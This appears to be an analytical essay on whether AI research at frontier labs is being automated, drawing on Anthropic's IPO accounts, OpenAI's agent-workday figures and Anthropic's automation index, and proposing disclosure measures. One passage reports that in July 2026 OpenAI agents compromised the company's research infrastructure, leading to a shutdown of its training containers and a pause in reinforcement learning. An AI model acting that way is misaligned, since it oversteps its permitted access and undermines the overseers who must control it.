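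Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. In the model, this requires each doubling of cumulative research input to yield at least one doubling of capability and at least one of efficiency. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 doublings for capability, measured by the limit it places on research capacity, but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations that vary the model's inputs across the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of such an acceleration.

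The efficiency estimate is a ratio of growth rates, and its denominator includes only the growth of research staff, about 0.86 a year in logarithms. Experiment compute has grown faster. As an upper bound for the denominator, Tadepalli uses 1.15, which gives compute a weight of two thirds and staff one third, roughly their shares of research spending. This lowers the central estimate for efficiency from 1.07 to 0.80, below the level that sustained acceleration requires. If part of the two thirds is agent inference, the weight on experiments is too high and the right estimate is between 0.80 and 1.07.

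## What the published accounts show so far

Anthropic is the first independent developer of frontier AI models to make its accounts public, so most of the evidence on staff and compute comes from its filings. It amended them again on 10 November 2026 to set a price range for its shares (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026), but the results in them still ran only to the end of September. It sold the shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November (The National, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

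The table combines figures that news organisations and analysts took from the filings with others calculated from those figures. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a dash means the reported figures are not enough for an estimate.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Operating costs | 3.30 | 16.98 | 17.52 |
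| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Research expense | about 1.9 | about 9.7 | — |
| Research compute | at least 1.20 | at least 5.93 | — |
| Staff cost, with stock | under 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.71 |
| Staff cost, without stock | — | at least 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Employees at end of period | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 5,300 | 5,300 |

Operating costs equal revenue plus the operating loss. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives a loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. A year earlier, the loss was 184 percent of revenue, or about $2.1 billion.

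Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar. Subtracting the third quarter leaves $3.1 billion for the first half. In the table, Anthropic's costs other than compute total $0.97 billion for the first half of 2025, so it spent at most that much on personnel.

The split between stock and other pay comes from comparing Anthropic's operating result with its adjusted result, which leaves out stock-based compensation and charitable charges. In the third quarter, the adjusted result was a profit of $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The unadjusted result was a loss of $0.6 billion. Of the $3.1 billion difference, $2.0 billion was for matching donations to charity, which leaves $1.1 billion of stock, the same amount that TechRadar reports. In the first half of 2026, the difference was $2.3 billion. Even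 if all of that was stock, other pay was at least $0.8 billion.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the headcount of about 5,300 from the filing. An estimate for a year earlier is possible because Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2025 was about $2.7 billion, so it had roughly 2,000 employees then.

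Anthropic's headcount grew about 2.7-fold in a year, during which Claude came to write most of the company's code. The average monthly cost of an employee rose from about $83,000 to $107,000 over the same year, so hiring explains more of the rise in staff cost than higher pay does.

### Why compute's share of costs fell

Compute fell from 71 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2025 to 53 percent in the first half of 2026. Greater use of agents should raise that share, but it fell even though the value of Anthropic's internal use of its models, at list prices, had overtaken its payroll excluding stock compensation by the end of the period.

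More than half of the fall in compute's share of costs came from fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that sales, marketing and partnership costs reached $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, and that partner fees accounted for $2.7 billion of the increase. Without that $2.7 billion, compute would have been 63 percent of costs. These fees depend on sales through partners, not on how Anthropic does research. A lab that sold the same amount directly to customers would report a higher compute share.

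Marketing and advertising added another $273 million. Together with partner fees, that accounts for nearly all of the increase in the sales line, so either Anthropic's sales payroll barely grew or the company records it elsewhere.

Staff cost rose by at least $2.1 billion, but this may not have pushed the compute share down. Total operating costs grew about fivefold, and staff cost grew faster than that only if it was below $0.6 billion in the first half of 2025. Based on the figures, it could have been as high as $0.97 billion.

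Lawsuits can also change compute's share of operating costs. Anthropic's operating costs for 2025 included $1.5 billion to settle Bartz, a copyright case. The company spent $7.3 billion on compute that year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Compute was 58 percent of operating costs with the settlement and 66 percent without it.

### Compute within research spending

A better test excludes spending on customers and partners and looks only at research and development. Tom's Hardware reports that this expense rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Subtracting the cost of serving customers and sales expenses from operating costs leaves $2.1 billion for research and administration in the earlier period and $11.4 billion in the later one. Research therefore cost at most $2.1 billion in the earlier period, and a fivefold rise would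 bring it to at most about $10.4 billion. Some of the money must have gone to administration, so the table uses $1.9 billion and $9.7 billion for research.

Compute made up at least $1.20 billion, or 62 percent, of the research expense in early 2025 and at least $5.93 billion, or 61 percent, in early 2026. Its share of research spending therefore hardly changed, while its share of all operating costs fell by 18 percentage points.

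Both research compute figures are minimums, partly because they exclude a generous allowance for free users. If free users had cost nothing, both percentages would be about 68. Rounding creates more uncertainty, because "about fivefold" could mean between 4.5 and 5.5. The 2026 percentage would then be between 56 and 68, and compute's share of research spending could have risen or fallen by six or seven points.

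The staff share can stay flat during rapid automation because agents still cost little compared with everything else. If internal use grew at a steady rate from January to September, and each dollar of use at list price cost Anthropic 15 cents, that use cost about $240 million in the first half of 2026. That is 2.5 percent of the research expense. Under the accounting formula, agents costing that much would lower a staff share of 30 percent to about 29 percent.

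Staff's share of research spending is harder to find, because Anthropic's reported personnel expense covers the whole company. Even if all its employees had worked in research, their pay would have made up 32 percent of that spending in the first half of 2026. The true figure must be lower, because Anthropic also employs salespeople, lawyers and accountants.

### Staff and compute by quarter

Quarterly figures exist only for the company as a whole. Compute cost for the second quarter of 2026 is revenue divided by 2.08, the ratio of revenue to compute cost that Sacra reported. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The last column shows the company-wide staff share, which is staff cost divided by the sum of staff and compute costs.

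| Quarter | Compute ($ billion) | Staff cost ($ billion) | Company-wide staff share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 2.05 | 0.49 | 19% |
| First, 2026 | 3.39 | 1.23 | 27% |
| Second, 2026 | 5.56 | 1.86 | 25% |
| Third, 2026 | 9.86 | 1.71 | 15% |

Staff costs grew faster than compute costs over the winter of 2025–26, so the company-wide staff share rose from 19 to 27 percent. As a measure of automation, that rise would suggest that people were taking work back from agents.

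The price of chips explains a good part of the fall to 15 percent in the third quarter, though the fall is large enough to look like automation. Anthropic's compute bill rose by $4.3 billion from the second quarter to the third. It spent $5.0 billion, just over half of the third-quarter bill, on more expensive compute bought at short notice. Anthropic does not say how much extra it paid for that compute.

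If the short-notice chips cost twice as much as comparable capacity, the premium was $2.5 billion. Without it, the company-wide staff share would have been 19 percent, so the premium would explain about four points of the ten-point fall in that share. Most of the rest would come from Anthropic using more chips, and a small part from an 8 percent fall in staff cost.

Stock affects the level as well. Leaving it out lowers the third-quarter share from 15 percent to 6.

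Compute rose from 53 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the second quarter to 56 percent in the third. Without the $2.0 billion donation charge, the third-quarter share would have been 64 percent, so the charge hid part of the increase. Rijo reports that Anthropic gives the charge and the short-notice compute as the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

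### How much of the compute agents could have used

Based on the earlier conversion from list prices, internal use cost Anthropic about $30 million in April, or 1.6 percent of its average monthly compute cost in the second quarter. The September figure matters more, but Anthropic's disclosures barely narrow it down, because most of the 250-fold growth since January could have come before or after April.

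The table shows September under different assumptions. An average month's compute in the third quarter cost $3.3 billion.

| Assumption | Value at list prices | Cost at 15 percent of list | Share of monthly compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth after April | $0.2 billion | $0.03 billion | 1% |
| Every employee uses $7,000 a working day | $0.8 billion | $0.12 billion | 4% |
| Steady growth from January to September | $6.5 billion | nearly $1 billion | 30% |
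| Growth on the same timetable as merged code | $15 billion | $2.2 billion | 67% |
| All compute that does not serve customers | $16 billion | $2.4 billion | 74% |

The last row is an upper limit on internal use. It assumes that serving customers cost 15 percent of revenue in the third quarter, as it did in the first half of the year. Internal use cannot account for everything else, because Anthropic was also training models.

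That makes the row above it hard to believe. Most of the growth in merged code came after May. If internal use had followed the same timetable, it would have grown only three- or fourfold by April and about 70-fold afterwards. That would have left only about $0.2 billion a month for all training runs and experiments, at a company releasing new models every few weeks. So either internal use per code change grew mostly in the spring, or internal use and merged code were never closely linked.

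Steady growth leaves enough compute for training, but it implies very high use per person. With 5,300 employees and 21 working days, $6.5 billion a month comes to about $58,000 per employee per day, compared with a little over $7,000 for OpenAI's researchers at the 90th percentile. If everyone at Anthropic used as much as those researchers, as the second row of the table assumes, the total would still be only 4 percent of compute.

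In September Anthropic reported that, in one of its own projects, about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological data, which helped to identify an enzyme system. Even if the agents had written every token with Fable 5.1, the most expensive model whose prices Sacra lists, the search would have cost $10,500 at list prices. To use $58,000 per working day, each employee would have to run more than five such searches.

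Price changes don't explain the difference. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4 percent of third-quarter revenue.

The assumption of steady growth could still be roughly right for internal use as a whole if most of that use was bulk work, such as generating the training data that Rai mentions. Most such work does not count as agent inference, so the 30 percent is better read as an upper estimate of agent inference than as a central one. The figure for research alone must be lower still, because Anthropic also counts use by its sales and operations teams. Use at the level of OpenAI's heavier users suggests a few percent.

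The range matters because its two ends lead to opposite conclusions about the third quarter. Adding the cost of internal use to staff cost gives a company-wide version of the combined labour share. If growth was steady, internal use cost about $0.2 billion in the second quarter and $1.7 billion in the third. It would then account for about a third of the increase in compute, and the combined share would have risen slightly, from 28 to 29 percent, because spending on agents offset the whole fall in the staff share.

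Suppose instead that internal use stayed at its April level through the second quarter and every employee used $7,000 a day in the third. The combined share would then fall from 26 percent to 18 percent, and nearly all the extra compute spending would have gone to customers, experiments, training or higher prices. Anthropic's published accounts are consistent with both scenarios.

Rijo reports that Anthropic says it may "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company bases this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, so the accounts neither support the claim nor provide a check on it.

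### MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI

Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. It used listing documents for the two Chinese companies and reports in The Information for Anthropic, whose staff costs it could not separate from other costs.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
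| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included in staff | 27% | 15% |

Staff costs made up 25 percent of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and research compute, and 28 percent of Z.ai's. Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026 was at most 34 percent. All three figures treat every employee as research staff, so the true shares were lower. The shares are not a sound basis for ranking the companies by automation, because the companies pay very different wages and Z.ai's compute figure covers only what it paid to outside providers.

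Epoch's "research compute" category also combines the uses of compute that matter most here, including final training runs, experiments and any agents that the companies' own engineers used. For Anthropic, the figure is the $4.1 billion that The Information said the company had spent on training its models. Epoch calculated Anthropic's cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion.

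Anthropic's filing now makes it possible to check those estimates. Epoch's two compute figures, based on leaked numbers, add up to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.3 billion that the Wall Street Journal took from the draft prospectus. But Epoch's estimate of total expenses was too low, at $9.7 billion, compared with operating costs of $11.1 billion even without the Bartz settlement. Subtracting compute leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else in Epoch's estimates, and $3.8 billion in the filed accounts.

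Epoch started from a projected loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often leave stock-based compensation out of that measure, which may explain much of the gap. Whatever the cause, when an outsider estimates staff cost as what is left after other costs, every error in the other figures carries over into that estimate, and so into the staff share.

Even figures based on official documents can conflict. Epoch's breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025. Its separate study of final training runs gives $141 million for the twelve months ending at the same time. Spending over twelve months can't be less than spending over nine of those months, so either the two figures use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

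OpenAI is harder to compare. It filed confidentially for a listing but has postponed it to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times, so its 2025 spending is known only from leaks and projections. Epoch AI's projection of OpenAI's research compute for that year combines final training runs, experiments and coding agents in a single number. The projection has no staff figure on the same basis, so the staff share can't be calculated from it.

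### What Anthropic has already agreed to buy

Contracts Anthropic has signed will probably lower its staff share next year, whatever its agents do. The amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, compared with compute spending at an annual rate of $39.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

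If all of the $70.7 billion becomes compute expense within the year and payroll stays at its third-quarter rate of $6.8 billion a year, the company-wide staff share will fall from 15 percent to 9 percent. To keep it at 15 percent, Anthropic would have to spend about $12 billion on staff, 80 percent more than it does now. The 9 percent figure is a rough estimate, because payments and expenses don't fall in exactly the same periods and Anthropic may buy more capacity at short notice.

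Anthropic can also leave some contracts early. Its agreement with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, nearly as much as Anthropic's monthly compute bill in the third quarter. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. The decision to keep or end this one contract could change the staff share more than a year of automation would.

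The listing could temporarily raise the staff share of spending if Anthropic granted employees stock that depended on going public and has to record the stock's accumulated cost in the fourth quarter of 2026.

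## Measurements that could separate automation from larger experiments

Anthropic's accounts could describe either a lab whose agents have taken over much of the research or one that mostly bought more chips. Other records that labs keep could better distinguish the two. The table lists five measurements an outsider might request and how each should change under automation, scaling of experiments, or both at once.

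| Sign | Automation | Scaling of experiments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inference as a separate line | Rises | Stays flat | Rises, though its share of the budget may not |
| Agent hours per staff hour | Rises | Stays flat | Rises |
| Experiment compute per researcher | Flat, or higher if agents set up extra trials or replace staff | Rises | Rises |
| Hiring | Slows for work that agents can do | Continues, but more slowly than compute grows | Could go either way |
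| Research output per employee | Rises | Rises | Rises most |

Agent inference and agent hours are the only measurements that should stay flat when a lab runs larger experiments without automating more of its work. An outsider needs to know how much inference agents use as well as what it costs, because falling prices can hide growing use.

Experiment compute per researcher can rise because experiments get larger or because agents let each researcher run more of them. The researcher who ran 50 trials a week instead of five, once agents did the setup, used ten times as much experiment compute although no single trial got larger. Splitting the figure into runs per researcher and chip-hours per run helps separate the two causes, since agents that do setup work mostly raise the number of runs, while scaling mostly raises their size. OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter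 since January 2025, and that number reached a record in August 2026. It rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot, and a lab can use extra compute for more runs as easily as for bigger ones.

Hiring is a poor sign of automation at a company that is growing fast. Rai reports that Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while Claude took over most of the company's coding. The mix of new staff may reveal more than the total. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for staff figures broken down by seniority and by whether staff are researchers or engineers. A lab whose agents can write code but can't choose experiments might stop hiring junior engineers and still compete for senior researchers.

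Research output has no agreed unit, so labs tend to report code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was about eight times its 2024 level. Anthropic's filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times. Unless the company changed how it counts, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and research output is very unlikely to have risen as much. Revenue per employee is an even worse measure of research output, because it depends on customer demand for models the lab has already built.

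### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI reports agent hours directly, adding up how long its agents run and converting the total into eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and by November the ratio was 5.7. Mink points out that this measures running time, not useful research.

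Agents can run day and night, so the ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays can be higher than the number of agents per person. One agent running continuously for a week would log 21 agent-workdays while a person worked five, a ratio of 4.2. August's ratio of 3.1 was therefore equivalent to about three quarters of one continuously running agent for each member of OpenAI's research organisation. In November, the equivalent was a little more than one.

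The ratio also depends on how fast the lab's chips run the model. At 70 tokens a second, an agent needs about 20 hours, or two and a half agent-workdays, to write the 5 million tokens it wrote for the researcher's program. If the chips ran the model twice as fast, the same program would take half as many agent-workdays. A lab with a faster system could therefore hand more work to agents and still report a lower ratio. It could also report a higher ratio just by leaving agents running while they wait for experiments to finish.

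OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents do is better evidence of automation. It sorts the agents' tokens by research activity, using a list from Epoch AI that covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small part of the total.

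OpenAI also found that researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of its main internal support channels, and it knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Spending figures don't show these declines, which suggest automation because a lab that only ran larger experiments would probably get more questions about broken ones. But over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

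### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to measure who leads each piece of work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the lab divides its compute. To measure the first, the company built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic had its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages and documents. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August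 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

An obvious weakness of the index is that models related to Claude grade Claude's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The index could also rise without any task passing from people to agents. Suppose staff lead 100 jobs in February. In August they lead the same 100, and agents lead 35 small jobs that nobody would have ordered before agents made them cheap. Agents now lead 26 percent of the jobs, though staff have given up none. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the amount of work that people lead as well as the share.

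Anthropic also disclosed that its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If the 30,000 agents ran around the clock every day, they logged about 24 agent-workdays for each employee's workday. If the figure describes office hours only, the ratio is about 6. Both are well above OpenAI's 3.1 for the same month, even though dividing by Anthropic's entire staff makes its ratio too low. Anthropic may use agents far more heavily, or it may count agents that OpenAI would treat as idle, so the ratios can't be reliably compared without a common definition of an active agent.

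The agent count does give a rough check on what these agents cost. Running 30,000 of them continuously for a month takes about 22 million agent-hours. In the earlier example, the agent used $350 worth of tokens at list prices in about 20 hours, or $18 an hour. OpenAI's figures imply a higher rate of at least $38 an hour, because its researchers each used at least $940 a day on average for 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours. At those rates, Anthropic's agents would have used $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion a month at list prices. At 15 cents per dollar of list price, that is 2 to 4 percent of the company's average monthly compute bill in the third quarter.

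The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI's hourly rate is a minimum and Anthropic has other platforms. But the calculation suggests that agents doing research and engineering were still cheap in August, and that bulk work accounted for most of Anthropic's internal use if that use was near the upper estimates.

Two safety figures set a much looser limit. Mint reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development and about 12 percent of the compute for *AI-driven* research. If AI-driven research is part of the larger total, it used at most about half of that total, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded the 6 percent. It isn't clear whether "AI-driven" compute includes the experiments that agents launch, but Anthropic must have separated this compute from the rest to calculate the 12 percent.

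### Heavy use and faster research

None of these measures shows how much faster research is going. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it had doubled the speed. That month, Claude led 26 percent of the work and 30,000 agents were running at once.

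These findings are compatible. Suppose the index weighted each task by the time it used to take, and agents instantly finished the 26 percent of work they led. The other 74 percent would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Agents' collaboration on the other tasks would speed it up further. But if those tasks include waiting for training runs or choosing among results, faster coding won't shorten them by much.

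Outsiders with much better access have struggled with the same question. Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain. Publishing every number in the table of signs would not remove that uncertainty, but it would show whether agents were doing more of the work, which is a simpler question than how much progress results.

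### Randomised experiments and manager surveys

Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to measure by experiment how well labour and compute substitute for each other. A lab would randomly assign different amounts of each to its research teams. Some teams might get twice the researchers, some twice the experimental compute, some both, and the rest neither. Because the assignment is random, differences in progress between teams could not come from falling chip prices or from managers giving the most compute to the best teams. Whitfill and Wu had to rely on past prices and an assumption about how labs respond to them, neither of which a randomized experiment would need.

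The experiment would be expensive. Adding five researchers to each of 20 five-person teams for three months would cost $20 million in staff alone, assuming $800,000 a year per researcher, as in the earlier example. The lab would also have to find 100 qualified people and take them off other work. Progress is hard to compare between teams with different projects, and teams that share code would benefit from each other's resources.

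Using AI labour in place of extra people, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would cost far less. It would also allow much larger changes, since a lab can give a team ten times as many agents but hardly ten times as many researchers. However, the result would describe how agents, rather than people, combine with compute, and agents may use compute differently. The agents in METR's speedrun test used their chips wastefully. Still, this result may be more useful for detecting automation. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of what more capable models add to productivity. A lab could run one by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before the others.

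The cheapest of the proposed measurements is a survey asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Under the production function used earlier, their answers are enough to calculate the elasticity of substitution. The table shows the answers well-informed managers would give at a lab where cognitive work accounts for 40 percent of spending and doubling both inputs doubles progress.

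| Elasticity | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% more progress | 43% more | 100% more |
| 1 | 32% more | 52% more | 100% more |
| 2 | 36% more | 56% more | 100% more |

An economist can use the third question to adjust the other answers for wasted effort. Managers may expect that doubling everything would yield less than double the progress, perhaps because teams would duplicate each other's work.

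Strong complements and strong substitutes differ by only 11 percentage points in the answer about researchers. A manager would have to guess more accurately than that to tell them apart, and there is little reason to expect such accuracy. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while staff at Anthropic reported about 4 times. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

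Asking managers about tenfold changes would make the answers implied by different elasticities easier to tell apart. Ten times the researchers would bring 1.6 times the progress if the elasticity is 0.5, and 3.5 times if it is 2. But no manager has experienced such a change, which is a good reason to test it with agents instead of asking people to imagine it.

### The pauses of 2026

Safety incidents interrupted research at OpenAI in 2026, and these interruptions might serve as natural experiments. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated workspaces where a model can run code. OpenAI restored the service with heavy restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August, it added restrictions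 on its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

Comparing progress during and after a pause shows how much one input contributed only if the pause removed only that input. If a pause stops both agents and training, and progress falls by 30 percent, the loss of agents could explain anywhere from none to all of the fall. A wider pause that also barred the most capable models from using tools would make the effect of losing agents even harder to isolate.

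OpenAI's staff were also doing work outside their normal research. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning compute went to testing safety and security improvements. Teams had to rebuild their workflows, so any slowdown includes the time that took. The lost experiments would affect models that OpenAI released months later, when much else had changed.

The August restrictions come closer to a usable experiment because they applied to one class of model. But most of the compute Astra lost went to other models, so total compute barely changed. The restrictions also limited both experiments on Astra and the use of Astra, so they don't show what agents contribute.

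The company's accounts would show even less. A lab keeps paying salaries and cloud contracts during a pause, so the share of its spending that goes to staff might not change.

A lab could learn more from a future pause by planning how it ends. It has to restore access in some order anyway, so it could restart training for everyone on the same day but give agents back to a randomly chosen half of the teams a week or two before the rest. The difference between the two groups would then reflect agents alone. This would provide some of what Cunningham and colleagues want with little extra effort, although a week or two is short for research and the lab would have to put safety ahead of random assignment.

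### Two earlier corrections to labour shares

Statisticians have already dealt with labour that accounts record as something else. When a factory replaces some of its employees with workers from a staffing agency, it records the agency's fee as a purchased service, and official statistics count the workers in the staffing industry. In *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (2012), Dey, Houseman and Polivka estimated how many agency workers were in US factories and added them to manufacturing employment. Leaving them out had made factories appear to employ fewer people and produce more per worker than they did.

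Suppose a factory spends $40 million on wages and $60 million on everything else. It then replaces employees who earn $10 million in total with the same number of agency workers, who cost $12 million including the agency's fee. Wages fall from 40 percent of the factory's spending to 29 percent, although the number of workers hasn't changed. If the agency's bill is counted as labour, labour's share is 41 percent.

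The combined labour share makes the same correction for agents, counting their cost with wages because of the work they do, whoever supplies it. Statisticians can add agency workers' hours to employees' hours because the two are much alike, but an agent's hour is not much like an employee's, as the trouble with OpenAI's ratio shows. A lab can therefore add agents' cost to its wages but should report their hours separately.

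The other precedent shows that changing a definition can change labour's measured share even when the business itself hasn't changed. US national accounts used to treat most business spending on software and research as a running cost. Statisticians later reclassified software spending as investment, and in 2013 they did the same for research and development. Suppose a company's output is worth $100 million, of which $65 million goes to wages and $35 million to its owners. If $10 million of those wages pay for research, the new treatment adds $10 million to output and assigns it to capital. Wages are still $65 million, but output is now $110 million, so labour's share falls from 65 to 59 percent.

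Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng found in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020) that counting spending on intellectual property products as investment accounts for the entire decline of the US labour share. A change of definition could easily distort a lab's figures too. A lab that began counting agent inference as labour in 2027, without restating 2026, would report a jump in its combined labour share even if its agents had done the same work in both years. It should publish the staff share alongside the combined share, and recalculate earlier periods whenever it changes a category.

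### A minimal disclosure

To let outsiders distinguish automation from larger experiments, a lab would have to disclose at least how much inference its agents use, measured at cost and in chip-hours and broken down by purpose. Outsiders would also need the lab's total for research compute and its staff cost. ASU 2024-03 will require listed companies to publish the staff cost. The example below shows what an invented lab might report if it spent $60 million on research staff in both years.

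| Use of research compute | Chip-hours, year 1 | Cost, year 1 | Chip-hours, year 2 | Cost, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents writing and reviewing code | 2 million | $4 million | 6 million | $15 million |
| Agents running and analysing experiments | 1 million | $2 million | 9 million | $22.5 million |
| All other research compute | 57 million | $114 million | 65 million | $162.5 million |
| Total | 60 million | $120 million | 80 million | $200 million |

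The totals alone would show an outsider that the staff share fell from 33 to 23 percent, but not why. The full table shows that $40 million of the $80 million increase came from chip prices rising from $2 to $2.50 an hour. Greater use of agents added $24 million, and additional experiments and training added $16 million. The combined labour share rose only from 36.7 to 37.5 percent, but agents used five times as many chip-hours, and most of that growth was in running and analysing experiments.

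Chip-hours are a better measure than list prices because the lab's margin doesn't affect them. Since chips differ in speed, the lab should convert all hours to the equivalent hours on one standard chip. It should charge every use the same average price, so that nobody can shift the cost of short-notice chips onto agents or away from them. To classify chip-hours by purpose, a lab could use the six phases that OpenAI already uses to sort its agents' tokens.

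Chip-hours would still understate growth when better software gets more work out of each chip. A lab could partly address this by publishing a price index for its research inputs along with its total spending, which Cunningham and colleagues also request.

The agents' share of spending would also help settle a disagreement within the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected. They roughly estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI models, raised research effort by at least 15 percent. In their model, the increase per point equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, inference would have to make up about half of research spending to reach the threshold.

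The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported works out to 9 percent per point. The model produces that figure only if inference takes at least 30 percent of research spending. But Anthropic's internal use probably cost about 2.5 percent of its research expense in the first half of 2026, which implies less than 1 percent per point. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues think very likely, or the share of spending greatly understates what agents contribute. The multiplier is also uncertain because it comes from older studies of other tasks, but a published figure for agent inference would remove one of the unknowns.

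### Labs' likely objections

Labs will probably object first that the figures would help competitors. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable for methods and results but weaker for a quarterly total of chip-hours, from which a rival could learn that agents are worth using but not how to use them. The cost column is more sensitive, because a rival could divide it by chip-hours to work out what the lab pays for chips. A lab could publish the hours and give the costs to a regulator in confidence.

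OpenAI has sorted its agents' tokens by activity, and Anthropic has calculated a separate figure for AI-driven research. These examples weaken another objection a lab might raise, that it can't sort its compute reliably. Some jobs will always be hard to classify, but publishing the sorting rule and keeping it the same every quarter would matter more than classifying every job correctly.

If labs publish chip-hours alongside a total, some people will mistake heavy use for fast progress. But labs have already published figures that are easier to misread: 250-fold growth in internal use, 45-fold growth in code, and 3.1 agent-workdays per workday.

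No lab will want to be the only one that discloses. Business Today reports that Anthropic has called on other labs to publish comparable measurements regularly. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. A common rule would mean that no lab had to disclose alone, and would prevent each lab from choosing the definition that suits it.

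Finally, outsiders may doubt the figures, since a lab that wanted to look cautious could label agents' work as experiments. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to let them monitor measurements like these. The evaluators could check the labels on a sample of jobs from the logs. An auditor could also check that the total chip-hours across all uses, multiplied by their average price, match the compute cost in the published accounts. This would stop a lab from leaving out hours, but it would not catch a lab that moved them between research categories.
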